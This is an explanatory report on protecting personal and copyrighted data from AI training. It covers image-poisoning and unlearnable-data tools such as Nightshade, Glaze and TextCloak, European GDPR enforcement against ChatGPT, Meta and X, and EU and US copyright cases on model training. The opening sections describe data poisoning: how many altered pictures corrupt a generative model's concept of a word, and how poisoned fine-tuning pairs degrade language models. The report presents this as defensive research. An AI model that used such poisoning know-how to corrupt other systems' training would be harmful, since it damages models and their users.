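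The attack needs few altered pictures because even a huge dataset has relatively few examples of most things. In one test, the team updated the image generator Stable Diffusion XL with 50,000 ordinary pictures and some altered ones. A hundred altered pictures spoiled 85 per cent of outputs for the chosen word. With 100 altered pictures for each of 250 words, the whole model deteriorated badly, though about a third of the new training material was then altered.

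A company that trains on billions of pictures is harder to affect. The team found that an attack on a word needed altered pictures equal to about 2 per cent of the clean pictures related to that word. If that ratio holds for LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned pictures, spoiling "fantasy" would take about 5,600 altered pictures and "portrait" nearly 400,000. These are rough estimates because the team measured the ratio on a much smaller dataset.

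A single picture altered with Nightshade therefore gives the photographer almost no protection. The tool is meant as a deterrent. If many people use it, a company that ignores requests not to scrape risks damaging its own model. Nightshade also does nothing specifically for the friend in the photographer's portrait, because it corrupts what a model learns about the word "portrait" but doesn't stop the model from learning the friend's face.

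### Certified protection

Experiments like these show how a protection performed against the networks that someone tried. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, wanted an upper limit on the accuracy of networks that nobody had tested. The team, led from Australia's national science agency, calls this limit the $(q,\eta)$-learnability of a dataset:

$$l_{(q,\eta)}=\inf\big\{t:\Pr_z[A(\hat\theta+z)\le t]\ge\bar q\big\},\qquad \bar q=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\eta/\sigma\big)$$

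Here $\hat\theta$ denotes the weights of a "surrogate" network that the data's owner trains on the protected pictures. $A$ is a network's accuracy on clean pictures, and $z$ is random noise added to the weights, with standard deviation $\sigma$. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance from the average into a probability. "Inf" means the lowest accuracy $t$ that satisfies the condition.

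The owner makes 1,000 noisy copies of the surrogate, measures each one's accuracy and ranks them from worst to best. With $q=0.9$, $\eta=1$ and $\sigma=0.8$, $\bar q$ is about 0.994, so the limit is roughly the accuracy of the 994th copy plus a small allowance for sampling error. If a network's weights are drawn from the same kind of random distribution, centred within $\eta$ of the surrogate, the theorem guarantees a probability of at least 90 per cent that its accuracy is at or below the limit.

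Wang and colleagues also designed new noise to lower this limit by working against many slightly different networks at once. With the settings above, the new noise gave limits of 13.72 per cent on CIFAR-10, 1.52 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 1.61 per cent on 100 ImageNet categories, compared with 15.17, 1.56 and 1.80 per cent for noise designed the older way.

The guarantee applies only to networks with the same structure as the surrogate and with weights drawn at random from the distribution. A company chooses its weights by training, and may look for ones that the random draws are likely to miss. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary training runs fall within the certified set, because the weights of ten networks they trained separately were very similar. But those weights typically differed by about 0.01, far less than the random noise in the certificate, so the 90 per cent figure can't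 be read as the chance that the protection will hold against a particular company.

In tests outside the certified set, they trained a network on the new protected CIFAR-10 pictures, and it reached only 11.62 per cent accuracy. They then trained it further on a fifth of the original clean training set, and accuracy rose to 72.37 per cent, compared with 78.55 per cent for the older noise. The new method helped, but most of the protection was lost in both cases.

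### How well the protections have lasted

Huang and colleagues reported an early weakness in 2021. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately disturbed examples, raised accuracy on protected CIFAR-10 pictures to about 79 per cent. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) added a third step to the min-min problem so that the noise would also withstand adversarial training.

Glaze's developers tested it against noise, compression and other processing, and artists still rated it successful more than 85 per cent of the time. But a year later, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that simple, widely available image processing was enough to overcome the popular tools of the time and restore good imitations. Their user study indicated that people could easily bypass every existing protection, and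 they said the tools gave artists "a false sense of security".

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that detects protected pictures and removes the protection. According to the University of Cambridge, where the lead author is a doctoral student, the system identified Nightshade pictures with 99.98 per cent accuracy in experiments and cleaned them. The researchers said they wanted to prompt better protection tools.

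Glaze's developers warned from the start that a later attack might defeat it, and described it as help for artists while legal and regulatory efforts continued. The University of Chicago's *Glaze* website says version 2.1 included changes to resist a new attack, and the current version is 2.2. An update only helps pictures that artists cloak with it. Anyone who downloaded a copy cloaked with an earlier version can keep it until a better way to remove the cloak appears.

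Nightshade's developers argued that even if a company detects the altered pictures and throws them out, the artist has still kept the work out of training. That made sense when the filters they tested missed about half of the altered pictures and a company could do little with those it found. Now a company may be able to clean a picture and train on it anyway, so the argument holds only for companies willing to leave the picture out, and those companies might have respected an ordinary opt-out.

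Researchers are still looking for more robust noise. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) and *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) are two recent proposals. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026) extends protection to the pictures and text used to fine-tune models that handle both. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) concerns the vulnerability of protected data when a company starts from a pretrained model. This weakness matters in practice because many companies do this, and such a model has already learned a lot about faces or birds before it is trained on the altered pictures.

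### Protecting text

Text is harder to alter because a writer can't change a word by a small numerical amount. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) explains that any method for text has to disrupt learning while keeping the text readable and its meaning intact. One method it covers, ExpShield, makes changes that readers don't see.

Wang and colleagues tested their certificate on a small set of film reviews, which a network had to classify as positive or negative. The certified limit on accuracy was 61 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The test was a proof of concept using an older type of network, very different from a modern language model.

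*TextCloak* (2026) alters the pairs of instructions and responses used to fine-tune large language models. It changes only the instructions, searching for edits that keep the text natural and its meaning intact but cause the trained model to make the most errors on new material. This could suit a company that publishes a specialised collection and can alter all of it. It would protect a person much less if their posts make up a tiny part of a general training set.

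Foley (2026), in *This free font "poisons" AI*, describes the font ShieldFont as a way to pollute unauthorised training. Scrapers usually collect a page's characters and ignore how a font draws them, so a font can affect that kind of scraping only if the stored characters differ from the ones people see. This mismatch would probably also cause trouble for search engines and screen readers.

### What a person would have to alter

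Altering a picture now does not affect copies that companies have already downloaded. Shan and colleagues acknowledged that this is a problem for established artists, whose older work is already in many collections. Artists who publish a lot can shrink the unprotected share of their work over time by cloaking new pieces. Over 40 per cent of surveyed artists with work online expected that cloaking everything new for a year would protect more than a fifth of their online work.

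How much data people must alter depends on their aim. An illustrator who wants to prevent imitation needs to cloak a good share of their own work, which is feasible. To stop a model from learning what portraits look like, people would have to alter nearly every portrait in the training set. Wang and colleagues present this requirement as an advantage, because a few protected pictures won't spoil a dataset for people who have permission to use it. Their experiments put the same noise on every picture in a category, which strangers posting on different websites would find hard to coordinate.

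Stronger protection also makes pictures look worse. At Glaze's standard setting, more than 92 per cent of artists were willing to post the cloaked version of a picture. At four times that strength, the changes were plainly visible and about a third of artists were still willing to post it. A photographer selling prints or a hospital publishing medical images might accept much less distortion.

The friend in the portrait can't do any of this alone, because the photographer controls the file.

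### Legal status

The GDPR, the CCPA and Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard do not require or recommend altering data in this way, and they give it no legal force. Wang and colleagues say their guarantee can support all three, and a technique can serve the same goals as a law without having any status under it. However, for "Australia's AI Safety Standard" they cite AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023, a different document about how organisations manage AI.

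The GDPR requires controllers to protect personal data with appropriate technical measures. A website that publishes its members' portraits could alter the images as one such measure, but after the results of 2024 and 2025 it would struggle to show that alteration alone was enough.

Cloaking the portrait does not change the friend's legal position either. She is still recognisable, so the GDPR still applies to the picture. The developer can't tell from invisible noise that she objects, so she would have to send an objection or a deletion request separately. Removing the noise does not by itself breach any of the three instruments, although copyright law has its own rules against circumventing technological protection.

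## European regulators apply the GDPR to language models, 2023 to 2024

Clearview could ignore European regulators because it had no customers in the EU to lose. OpenAI had no European office either when it released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but by March 2023 about 1.8 million people in Italy were using it each month. The Italian privacy regulator, the Garante, therefore had leverage over OpenAI that it had never had over Clearview.

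### The Italian order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats, and it could also have shown them names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after reading about the fault in the press, and soon widened it to other concerns. According to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the investigation, the Garante suspected that OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected and had no legal basis for training on the data. ChatGPT also produced false statements about real people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it set a minimum age of 13.

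On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body.

Twelve days later, the Italian regulator, the Garante, set OpenAI nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). Seven were due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining the training and give people a tool for objecting to it, whether or not they used ChatGPT. It had to correct false personal data in ChatGPT's answers on request or, if the technology did not allow that, erase the data. It had to choose consent or legitimate interest, instead of its contract with users, as the legal basis for training on their chats. Other conditions concerned age checks and a publicity campaign, agreed with the Garante, to tell Italians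 that OpenAI had probably collected their data.

OpenAI chose legitimate interest as its legal basis, and at the end of April the Garante let ChatGPT return. The IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, a notice from an association of privacy professionals, mentions a new form that let people in the EU opt out of training. OpenAI later confirmed to the Garante that it had at first offered no opt-out to people who didn't use ChatGPT. The Italian order therefore led OpenAI to give these people a way to opt out.

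At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI said that after a deletion request, it kept the person's data out of ChatGPT's answers and filtered it out of the training data for future models. It did not offer to change the model already in use. OpenAI argued that the data had to be considered "dematerialised" once software had split the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) for training.

### The fine and the Rome judgment

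In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine for OpenAI, about 1.6 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023. Of this, €9 million was for failings over the legal basis, information and age checks. OpenAI was fined €5.68 million for running the publicity campaign without first agreeing the content with the Garante, and €320,000 for reporting the chat fault to the Irish regulator instead of the Italian one.

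The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis before launching ChatGPT, since the first draft of its legitimate interest assessment dated from 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch. It did not decide that training on scraped data was unlawful. OpenAI replied that the GDPR had applied only once people in the EU discovered and used the service. The Garante held that the GDPR applied from launch, because OpenAI had intended to offer the service worldwide. It dated the breach from that day, so it did not rule on scraping OpenAI had done before offering anything in Europe.

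The Garante passed the Irish regulator the question of whether legitimate interest could justify the training at all. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where its main establishment is. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante kept jurisdiction over the breaches it considered complete before that date.

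In March 2025 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision because the Garante had kept part of the case. The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead regulator when a company sets up in the EU before a final decision. She found no legal basis for treating completed breaches differently, so the Garante could lawfully open its case in January 2024 but should have sent all of it to Ireland a few weeks later.

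The judge decided the case on jurisdiction and did not examine OpenAI's nine other grounds, including the one on the legal basis for training. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga made the same point in June 2026. By then the Garante had removed its decision from its website, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Garante's reasoning on training data still shows how it thought about the issue, but has no legal force.

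The judgment also lets a foreign company under investigation change its regulator by opening a genuine office elsewhere in the EU before the first regulator finishes. An office that exists only on paper should not be enough, because the 2019 opinion requires a real and lasting operation.

### The ChatGPT task force

Until February 2024, every national regulator in the EU could investigate OpenAI separately. In 2023 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) set up a task force to keep their investigations consistent, and it published the *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (May 2024). The report's conclusions are preliminary and do not bind the national investigations, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024).

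The regulators in the task force did not rule out legitimate interest as a legal basis for scraping, but they limited the arguments a developer can make. A person has not necessarily "manifestly made public" a sensitive fact that anyone can find online, so a developer cannot assume that Article 9's exception covers the data it scrapes. A developer is exempt from informing people only if it fully meets the exemption's conditions, and it cannot justify a breach by claiming that compliance is technically impossible.

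Regulators were firmest on accuracy. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could make things up, and the task force considered this useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). When OpenAI could not correct a false statement, it suggested that people ask for erasure instead, according to GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. If ChatGPT invented a criminal record for the photographer's friend, she could probably stop it from repeating the claim but might not be able to get the claim corrected.

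### Ireland's interventions over Meta and X

Most large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, which makes Ireland's Data Protection Commission their lead regulator. In 2024 the commission dealt with two companies that wanted to train models on their users' posts.

In spring 2024, Meta told European users that from 26 June it would train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, relying on legitimate interest. Users who objected had to fill in a form. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and on 14 June, after talks with the Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta paused the plan. Meta had no reason to notify people who appeared in users' photos but had no account themselves.

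X was already using public posts to train its chatbot Grok, under a setting that was on by default. In August the Commission used its power to ask the Irish High Court for an urgent order for the first time. X agreed to suspend its use of European users' posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. On 4 September it made that commitment permanent, and the case ended.

Both interventions worked faster than the Italian fine, but X and Meta backed down before anyone ruled on whether legitimate interest covered the training. Meta went ahead with a revised plan in 2025 after a German court refused to stop it. On the day the X case ended, the Commission put four questions to the EDPB to get a common answer, noting that the national regulators had no agreed position. The first was whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data.

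### Does a model contain personal data?

The data protection regulator of the German city-state of Hamburg argued in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that a language model stores no personal data. Its reasons were similar to OpenAI's.

A tokenizer might split the friend's surname into three fragments, each of which also occurs in many unrelated words. The trained model contains weights that reflect how tokens tend to follow one another, but no stored sentences. The Court of Justice has treated some strings of characters, such as IP addresses, as personal data, but the Hamburg authority argued that these identify a particular person, while a token or a weight does not. It also argued that a model that produces probable text can state a fact about someone by coincidence, and that extracting such facts deliberately may take more effort than the law expects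 anyone to make.

If this is right, storing or passing on a model would not be processing under the GDPR. The friend could exercise her rights over the training dataset and a chatbot's output about her, but not over the weights. A company could also lawfully use a model that someone else had trained unlawfully. The Hamburg authority still insisted that training, prompts and outputs must comply with the GDPR.

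The argument from tokens is its weakest part. Any computer file breaks a name into pieces that mean nothing separately, and compressing a list of patients does not make it anonymous. Anonymity depends on whether someone can put the pieces back together. The EDPB took this view later in the year, noting that information can relate to a person even when it is stored only in an encoding that hides the connection.

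Coincidence is a better argument, but only for some outputs. A model may guess that a woman called Giulia is Italian without having read about her, but it is very unlikely to guess her telephone number. If a model reliably gives the right number in reply to a name, the prompt doesn't supply the link between them, and the model has no search tool, then the link must come from the weights.

The Hamburg authority still has a point about effort, because a fact that comes out only after thousands of specialised queries is less accessible than one that comes out when a user types a name. The Swiss lawyer David Rosenthal took a middle position in July 2024, arguing that a model can contain personal data, but only from the standpoint of someone likely to use a prompt that brings the data out.

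The Hamburg paper covered only language models. Its argument about tokens does not apply as clearly to the image model in the portrait example, where typing a person's name as a prompt may be enough to produce a nearly identical photograph, as happened with Ann Graham Lotz.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024. It declined to say that models trained on personal data are always anonymous or that they never are. It said that some models can never be anonymous because their purpose is to provide personal data, such as a model trained to imitate a particular person's voice or one designed to answer questions about named people from its training data.

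For all other models, the chance of getting personal data out must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a model that has memorised even one portrait out of a billion fails the test. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else, including people not meant to have access, is reasonably likely to use. They should look at cost, time and available technology, so a model that passes one year could fail later because of a new attack.

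The developer has to produce the evidence. The EDPB lists what a regulator might examine, while stressing that no item settles the matter:

- **Sources and preparation:** whether the developer avoided sources full of personal data, and filtered or pseudonymised what it did collect.
- **Training method:** whether it took steps against memorisation. One is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single example has much effect on the weights.
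- **Tests:** whether it tried known attacks, such as working out if a certain record was in the training data (membership inference) or reconstructing examples from the model. Passing a test shows resistance only to that attack.
- **Records:** risk assessments, audits and test reports, with details of who ran the tests and how.

Output filters make it harder to extract data through a chat window, but they do not protect weights that anyone can download and run without the filters. The EDPB therefore allows a regulator to expect less testing of a model that only a company's employees can access than of one released to the public.

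If a developer's records don't support its claim of anonymity, the regulator can treat that as a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance. The Hamburg position was based on the nature of all language models, whereas the EDPB requires each developer to prove its own claim. The EDPB did not set a numerical threshold for "insignificant", however, so two regulators could disagree about the same test results.

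### Legitimate interest in scraping and training

Opinion 28/2024 also applies the three conditions for legitimate interest to AI. On the first, the EDPB accepts that developing a chatbot to assist users can be a legitimate interest if the developer describes it clearly. In a footnote, the EDPB lists infringement of intellectual property rights as one factor that may count against an interest being lawful. The photographer's copyright could therefore help the friend, because a developer that copied the portrait unlawfully may have trouble calling its interest legitimate.

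Necessity depends mostly on how much personal data is used and whether there are alternatives. Using personal data is not necessary if the developer could reach its aim with a model that involves none. Otherwise the regulator should ask whether the amount is proportionate. Replacing names with invented ones can help a developer meet this test. It suits language models particularly well because learning how language works often doesn't depend on the identity of the people in a text. It would work equally well for the friend's caption, but her face is harder to replace if the model is supposed to learn what faces look like.

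The balancing test depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB tells regulators to consider whether the data were public, what kind of website they came from and its privacy settings, whether the person has any relationship with the developer, and whether she knows that the data are online. A sentence about AI training in the developer's privacy policy does not by itself create an expectation. The EDPB also considers scraping risky because it is indiscriminate and affects so many people, some of whom may start to censor themselves. Most of these factors favor the friend, although the photographer put the portrait on the open web.

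A developer that would fail the balancing test can add safeguards, but they count only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. Deleting data it had no right to keep, for example, doesn't count. The examples for scraping include skipping websites that object through robots.txt and leaving out sources on especially sensitive subjects. A developer could also wait between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people have time to act, and let anyone opt out without giving reasons. It could keep a list on which people name the pages where they appear, even before it scrapes them. Most of these safeguards favour people who already know about the data collection. The friend can't add the photographer's website to a list she has never heard of, whereas replacing her name would protect her without any effort on her part.

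The EDPB does not say how much weight each measure carries, so a developer cannot work out in advance how many it needs. It also leaves aside sensitive data, which may be the biggest legal problem with scraping. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, the prohibition in Article 9 covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies. On a strict reading, hardly any large scraped dataset would be lawful. The EDPB quotes the ruling but does not explain how a developer scraping millions of pages could comply with it.

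### Using a model that someone trained unlawfully

Suppose the developer had no legal basis for using the portrait and trained the model anyway. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

| Personal data in the model? | Who uses it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The developer that trained it | Regulators judge case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. If the developer relies on legitimate interest again, the breach counts against it. |
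| Yes | Another company | That company should have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach. The greater the risk to people, the closer the check. |
| No, the developer made the model anonymous | Either | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the original breach should not affect its use. |

A company that builds a product on another company's model therefore cannot treat the lawfulness of the training as solely the supplier's responsibility. Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must declare that they comply with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat such a declaration as conclusive. It is unclear how thoroughly the company must check the training itself. A small company can find out whether a regulator has fined its supplier, but it has little chance of inspecting a training dataset that the supplier keeps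 secret.

The last situation comes close to the Hamburg result, except that the developer must first prove anonymity. It also seems to reward the breach, because a developer could scrape the portrait unlawfully, train the model on it and keep running the model as long as nobody can extract the portrait. By contrast, the FTC's orders against Everalbum and WW made the companies destroy what they had built.

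European regulators can still punish the original scraping even if the finished model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board says they may also order a developer to erase part of a dataset, all of it or the model itself. Such an order must be proportionate, so a regulator would weigh how serious the breach was and whether retraining would solve the problem. It would be hard to justify destroying a model over one portrait among billions, though a complaint about that portrait would carry more weight as one of thousands.

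### What national regulators have added

The EDPB left national regulators to decide on each model and choose the penalty. National laws may also differ. Italy's data protection code, for example, forbids the use of data processed in breach of the rules. In an April 2025 presentation, the EDPB (2025) listed guidelines on web scraping among its next tasks, and published the draft in 2026.

The French CNIL filled some of the gaps sooner, with practical guidance issued during 2025. In June it told developers who rely on legitimate interest to set their collection criteria before scraping, to delete irrelevant material promptly and not to scrape websites whose operators clearly object, for instance through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA. In July it described how to test whether a model is anonymous.

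The CNIL's February guidance dealt with requests like the friend's. If a developer cannot find her in its data, she can supply more information, such as the web address of the page with the portrait. If the model has memorised her data, the CNIL would like the developer to retrain it, but accepts that the cost and difficulty may make this disproportionate, in which case the developer can filter the outputs instead. The developer would probably filter her name from the outputs and remove her portrait from the next training set, which is roughly what OpenAI told the Garante in 2024 that it was already doing.

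## Copyright rules for model training in the EU and the US, 2019 to 2026

A novelist could do very little under the GDPR about a company that trained a model on her book, because the company could delete her name and keep the story. The regulation protects only living people, not the publishers or record companies that own the rights. The CCPA offers the novelist even less because it excludes publicly available information. Copyright, unlike these laws, protects the wording of a novel or the melody and lyrics of a song. The owner can sell the copyright or leave it to heirs, and can sue over copying that reveals no personal information.

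Training a model involves copying, so the dispute is over when a developer may copy without permission. The EU wrote exceptions into a directive in 2019, while the United States leaves the question to judges, who have disagreed.

### The EU's exceptions for text and data mining

The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive defines text and data mining (TDM) as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. It required member states to adopt two exceptions by June 2021:

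| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone, including companies |
| For what purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Must have lawful access to the work | Yes | Yes |
| Can the owner opt out? | No | Yes |
| How long they may keep copies | As long as the research needs them, including to verify results | As long as the mining needs them |

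Neither exception requires payment. The general exception lets a developer copy a work unless its owner has opted out under Article 4(3) by expressly reserving the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for material online. According to the directive's preamble, owners can do this through metadata or a website's terms and conditions. Australia's government has rejected an exception of this kind.

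The EU's legislators agreed on these rules before generative models became common products, and Verfassungsblog (2025) notes a continuing debate about the exceptions. Critics say the lawmakers had in mind software that extracts facts from texts, not software that learns to write competing texts. But the definition does not make that distinction, and any model training involves an automated search for patterns. The later AI Act also requires model developers to respect reservations under Article 4(3), which would make little sense if the exception never covered model training.

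### Kneschke v LAION

The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the Hamburg nonprofit that published the LAION-5B dataset, in an early test of these exceptions. In 2021 LAION's software downloaded each picture from a list of web images and their descriptions, checked whether the description matched the picture, and kept the link if it did. One picture was a watermarked preview of a photograph by Kneschke on a stock agency's website. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated programs from downloading or scraping its content.

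The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024. It held that building the dataset was scientific research, since a dataset is a step towards later findings and LAION gave it away free. Companies' use of the dataset did not change this. Owners can't opt out of the research exception, so the court did not have to decide whether the agency's terms were a valid reservation of rights. But it remarked that a sentence in ordinary language might count as machine-readable if software could interpret it.

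In December 2025 Hamburg's higher regional court rejected Kneschke's appeal and held that LAION could rely on the general exception too. The court found that Kneschke had not shown that 2021 technology could reliably interpret a ban written in ordinary English. It allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

The court based its answer on the technology of the time, so the same sentence might bind a company that scrapes the website in 2026, when language models can easily read terms of use. A coded signal such as robots.txt is still safer for the owner.

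The judgments concern only the copy that LAION made to check the picture's description. A company that follows LAION's links and downloads the pictures to train a commercial model makes its own copies and must satisfy Article 4 itself. The dataset makes the company's work much easier, but LAION's research status does not pass to the company.

### What the AI Act adds

Copyright owners who reserve their rights usually can't tell whether a developer has respected the reservation. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes two duties meant to help. They apply to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, including providers of openly released models. Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(c) has required providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations with "state-of-the-art technologies".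 Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

According to the AI Act's preamble, these duties apply wherever a company trains its model. Copyright law is territorial, so American law would ordinarily govern copying done in the United States, but the AI Act makes respecting European reservations a condition of selling the model in the EU. The preamble is not binding by itself, and a provider could dispute how far its policy for complying with EU copyright law has to cover copying done outside the EU.

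The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. A provider has to name the large public datasets it used, say whether it obtained private datasets, and state whether it trained on users' data or on material generated by other models. It doesn't have to list individual works. For scraped material, it must describe its crawlers and list the top 10 per cent of domain names by the amount of content taken from them. Smaller companies may list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A newspaper can therefore probably find out whether a developer scraped its site, but a photographer with a small website probably can't. California has its own disclosure law for training data.

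A voluntary code of practice, also from July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply. Under its copyright chapter, signatories promise not to bypass paywalls and similar barriers when crawling, and to exclude websites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent commercial infringers. They also promise to follow robots.txt and other recognised signals, take steps to stop their models from producing infringing copies, and give copyright owners a contact point for complaints. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

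The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to comply and restrict the model's sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the preamble, the Commission's AI Office should not check training data work by work, so a photographer who suspects that a developer ignored her reservation still has to bring her own copyright case. The summary may help her with evidence, but the Act gives her no separate claim for damages.

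### Memorised lyrics in Munich

GEMA, the German society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models did not store particular texts and that users were responsible for what their prompts produced.

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on its copyright claims against OpenAI. It concluded that the models had memorised the song lyrics, because the lyrics were too long and the outputs too similar to them for coincidence. The court held that the models themselves contained copies, even though the lyrics existed only as numerical values spread across the weights, because a work can be fixed in a form that people need technical help to perceive. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, since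 the users had asked simple questions and OpenAI had chosen the training data and run the models.

The court ruled that the TDM exception did not protect OpenAI. It accepted that the exception can cover copies a developer makes while assembling and analysing a dataset. But it held that a lasting copy of the lyrics inside the model is not part of that analysis and interferes with the songwriters' ability to earn money from their work. On this reasoning, a developer may lawfully train on a song and still infringe if the model memorises it.

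Hamburg's privacy regulator and the EDPB disagree over whether a model contains personal data, and copyright law raises a similar question about protected works. The Munich court inferred from a model's outputs that its weights contained the texts. That inference is strongest when the model reproduces a text almost in full after a short question.

GEMA won again in July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". Suno denied copying the works directly but admitted using some of them, including "Forever Young", during development, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by a German music site. The court prohibited Suno from reproducing certain works or training on them without permission, and ordered it to disclose information about its profits. The court also found that Suno owed damages, according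 to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026), but the final amount is still open. Neither judgment is final, and the OpenAI case was under appeal when the Suno ruling came out.

### Like Company v Google

A case before the EU's Court of Justice could be the first to settle these questions for the whole EU. The Hungarian news publisher Like Company sued Google after its chatbot, now called Gemini, answered a question about one of the publisher's articles, on a plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice. Two concern whether training a language model is reproduction and, if so, whether Article 4 permits it, according to the wording quoted in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (2025). The other two concern the chatbot's answers.

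Before many judgments, an Advocate General gives the Court an independent opinion, which the judges often follow but do not have to. Advocate General Szpunar (2026) delivered his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November. He advised the Court not to answer the two training questions, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He discussed them anyway, but warned that some of his views on the hypothetical matters were provisional.

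Szpunar concluded that training involves reproducing protected works, but that the text and data mining (TDM) exception covers this. He also found that model training could pass the "three-step test", an international limit on copyright exceptions. Under this test, an exception may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. His conclusions are considerably more favourable to developers than the outcome in the Suno case, but owners can still refuse by properly reserving their rights under Article 4(3).

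Szpunar was stricter about Gemini's answers. Gemini can look up current web pages and pass their text to the model with the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. He considered this an online use of a press publication, which can come under a special right that the 2019 directive gives news publishers. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Google could infringe by getting past a paywall to fetch an article, or by giving an answer that follows the article's phrasing so closely that people don't need to read the article. The facts in an article remain free to use.

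The Court has not yet ruled. If it follows Szpunar's advice and declines to answer the training questions, his analysis will influence national courts but not bind them, so the appeal judges in Munich could still decide differently.

### Fair use in the United States

The US Copyright Act has no specific exception for data mining. Developers rely on fair use, for which a judge weighs four factors:

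1. **The purpose and character of the use.** Commercial use counts against the copier. A "transformative" use, which serves a new purpose or adds something new, counts in its favour.
2. **The nature of the work.** A novel gets more protection than a list of facts.
3. **The amount used,** compared with the whole work.
4. **The effect on the market for the work,** including markets that the owner might reasonably enter.

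No single factor has to be decisive, but judges tend to give the most weight to the purpose and the market. In 2025, three federal trial judges applied this test to AI training and disagreed about both factors.

### Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence

Ross, a startup, built a search engine for lawyers that would compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train the engine, each with a legal question and several passages from court judgments, graded by how well they answered the question. The contractor's staff used Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law, to write many of the questions. Ross's engine returned only passages from the judgments, which are not under copyright, so its users never saw the headnotes.

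In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas held that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use. The nature of the headnotes and the amount used favoured Ross, but the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market favoured Thomson Reuters, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. Ross had copied the headnotes to build a competing product. Bibas also took into account harm to a potential market for AI training data, whether or not Thomson Reuters had itself used the headnotes to train AI.

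In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, the law professor Sag (2025) found that Judge Bibas gave little explanation of why the case differed from *Google Books* and similar cases, in which courts allowed companies to copy whole works as an intermediate step towards a search tool or a plagiarism checker. Bibas's main reason was that Ross's tool did much the same job as Westlaw.

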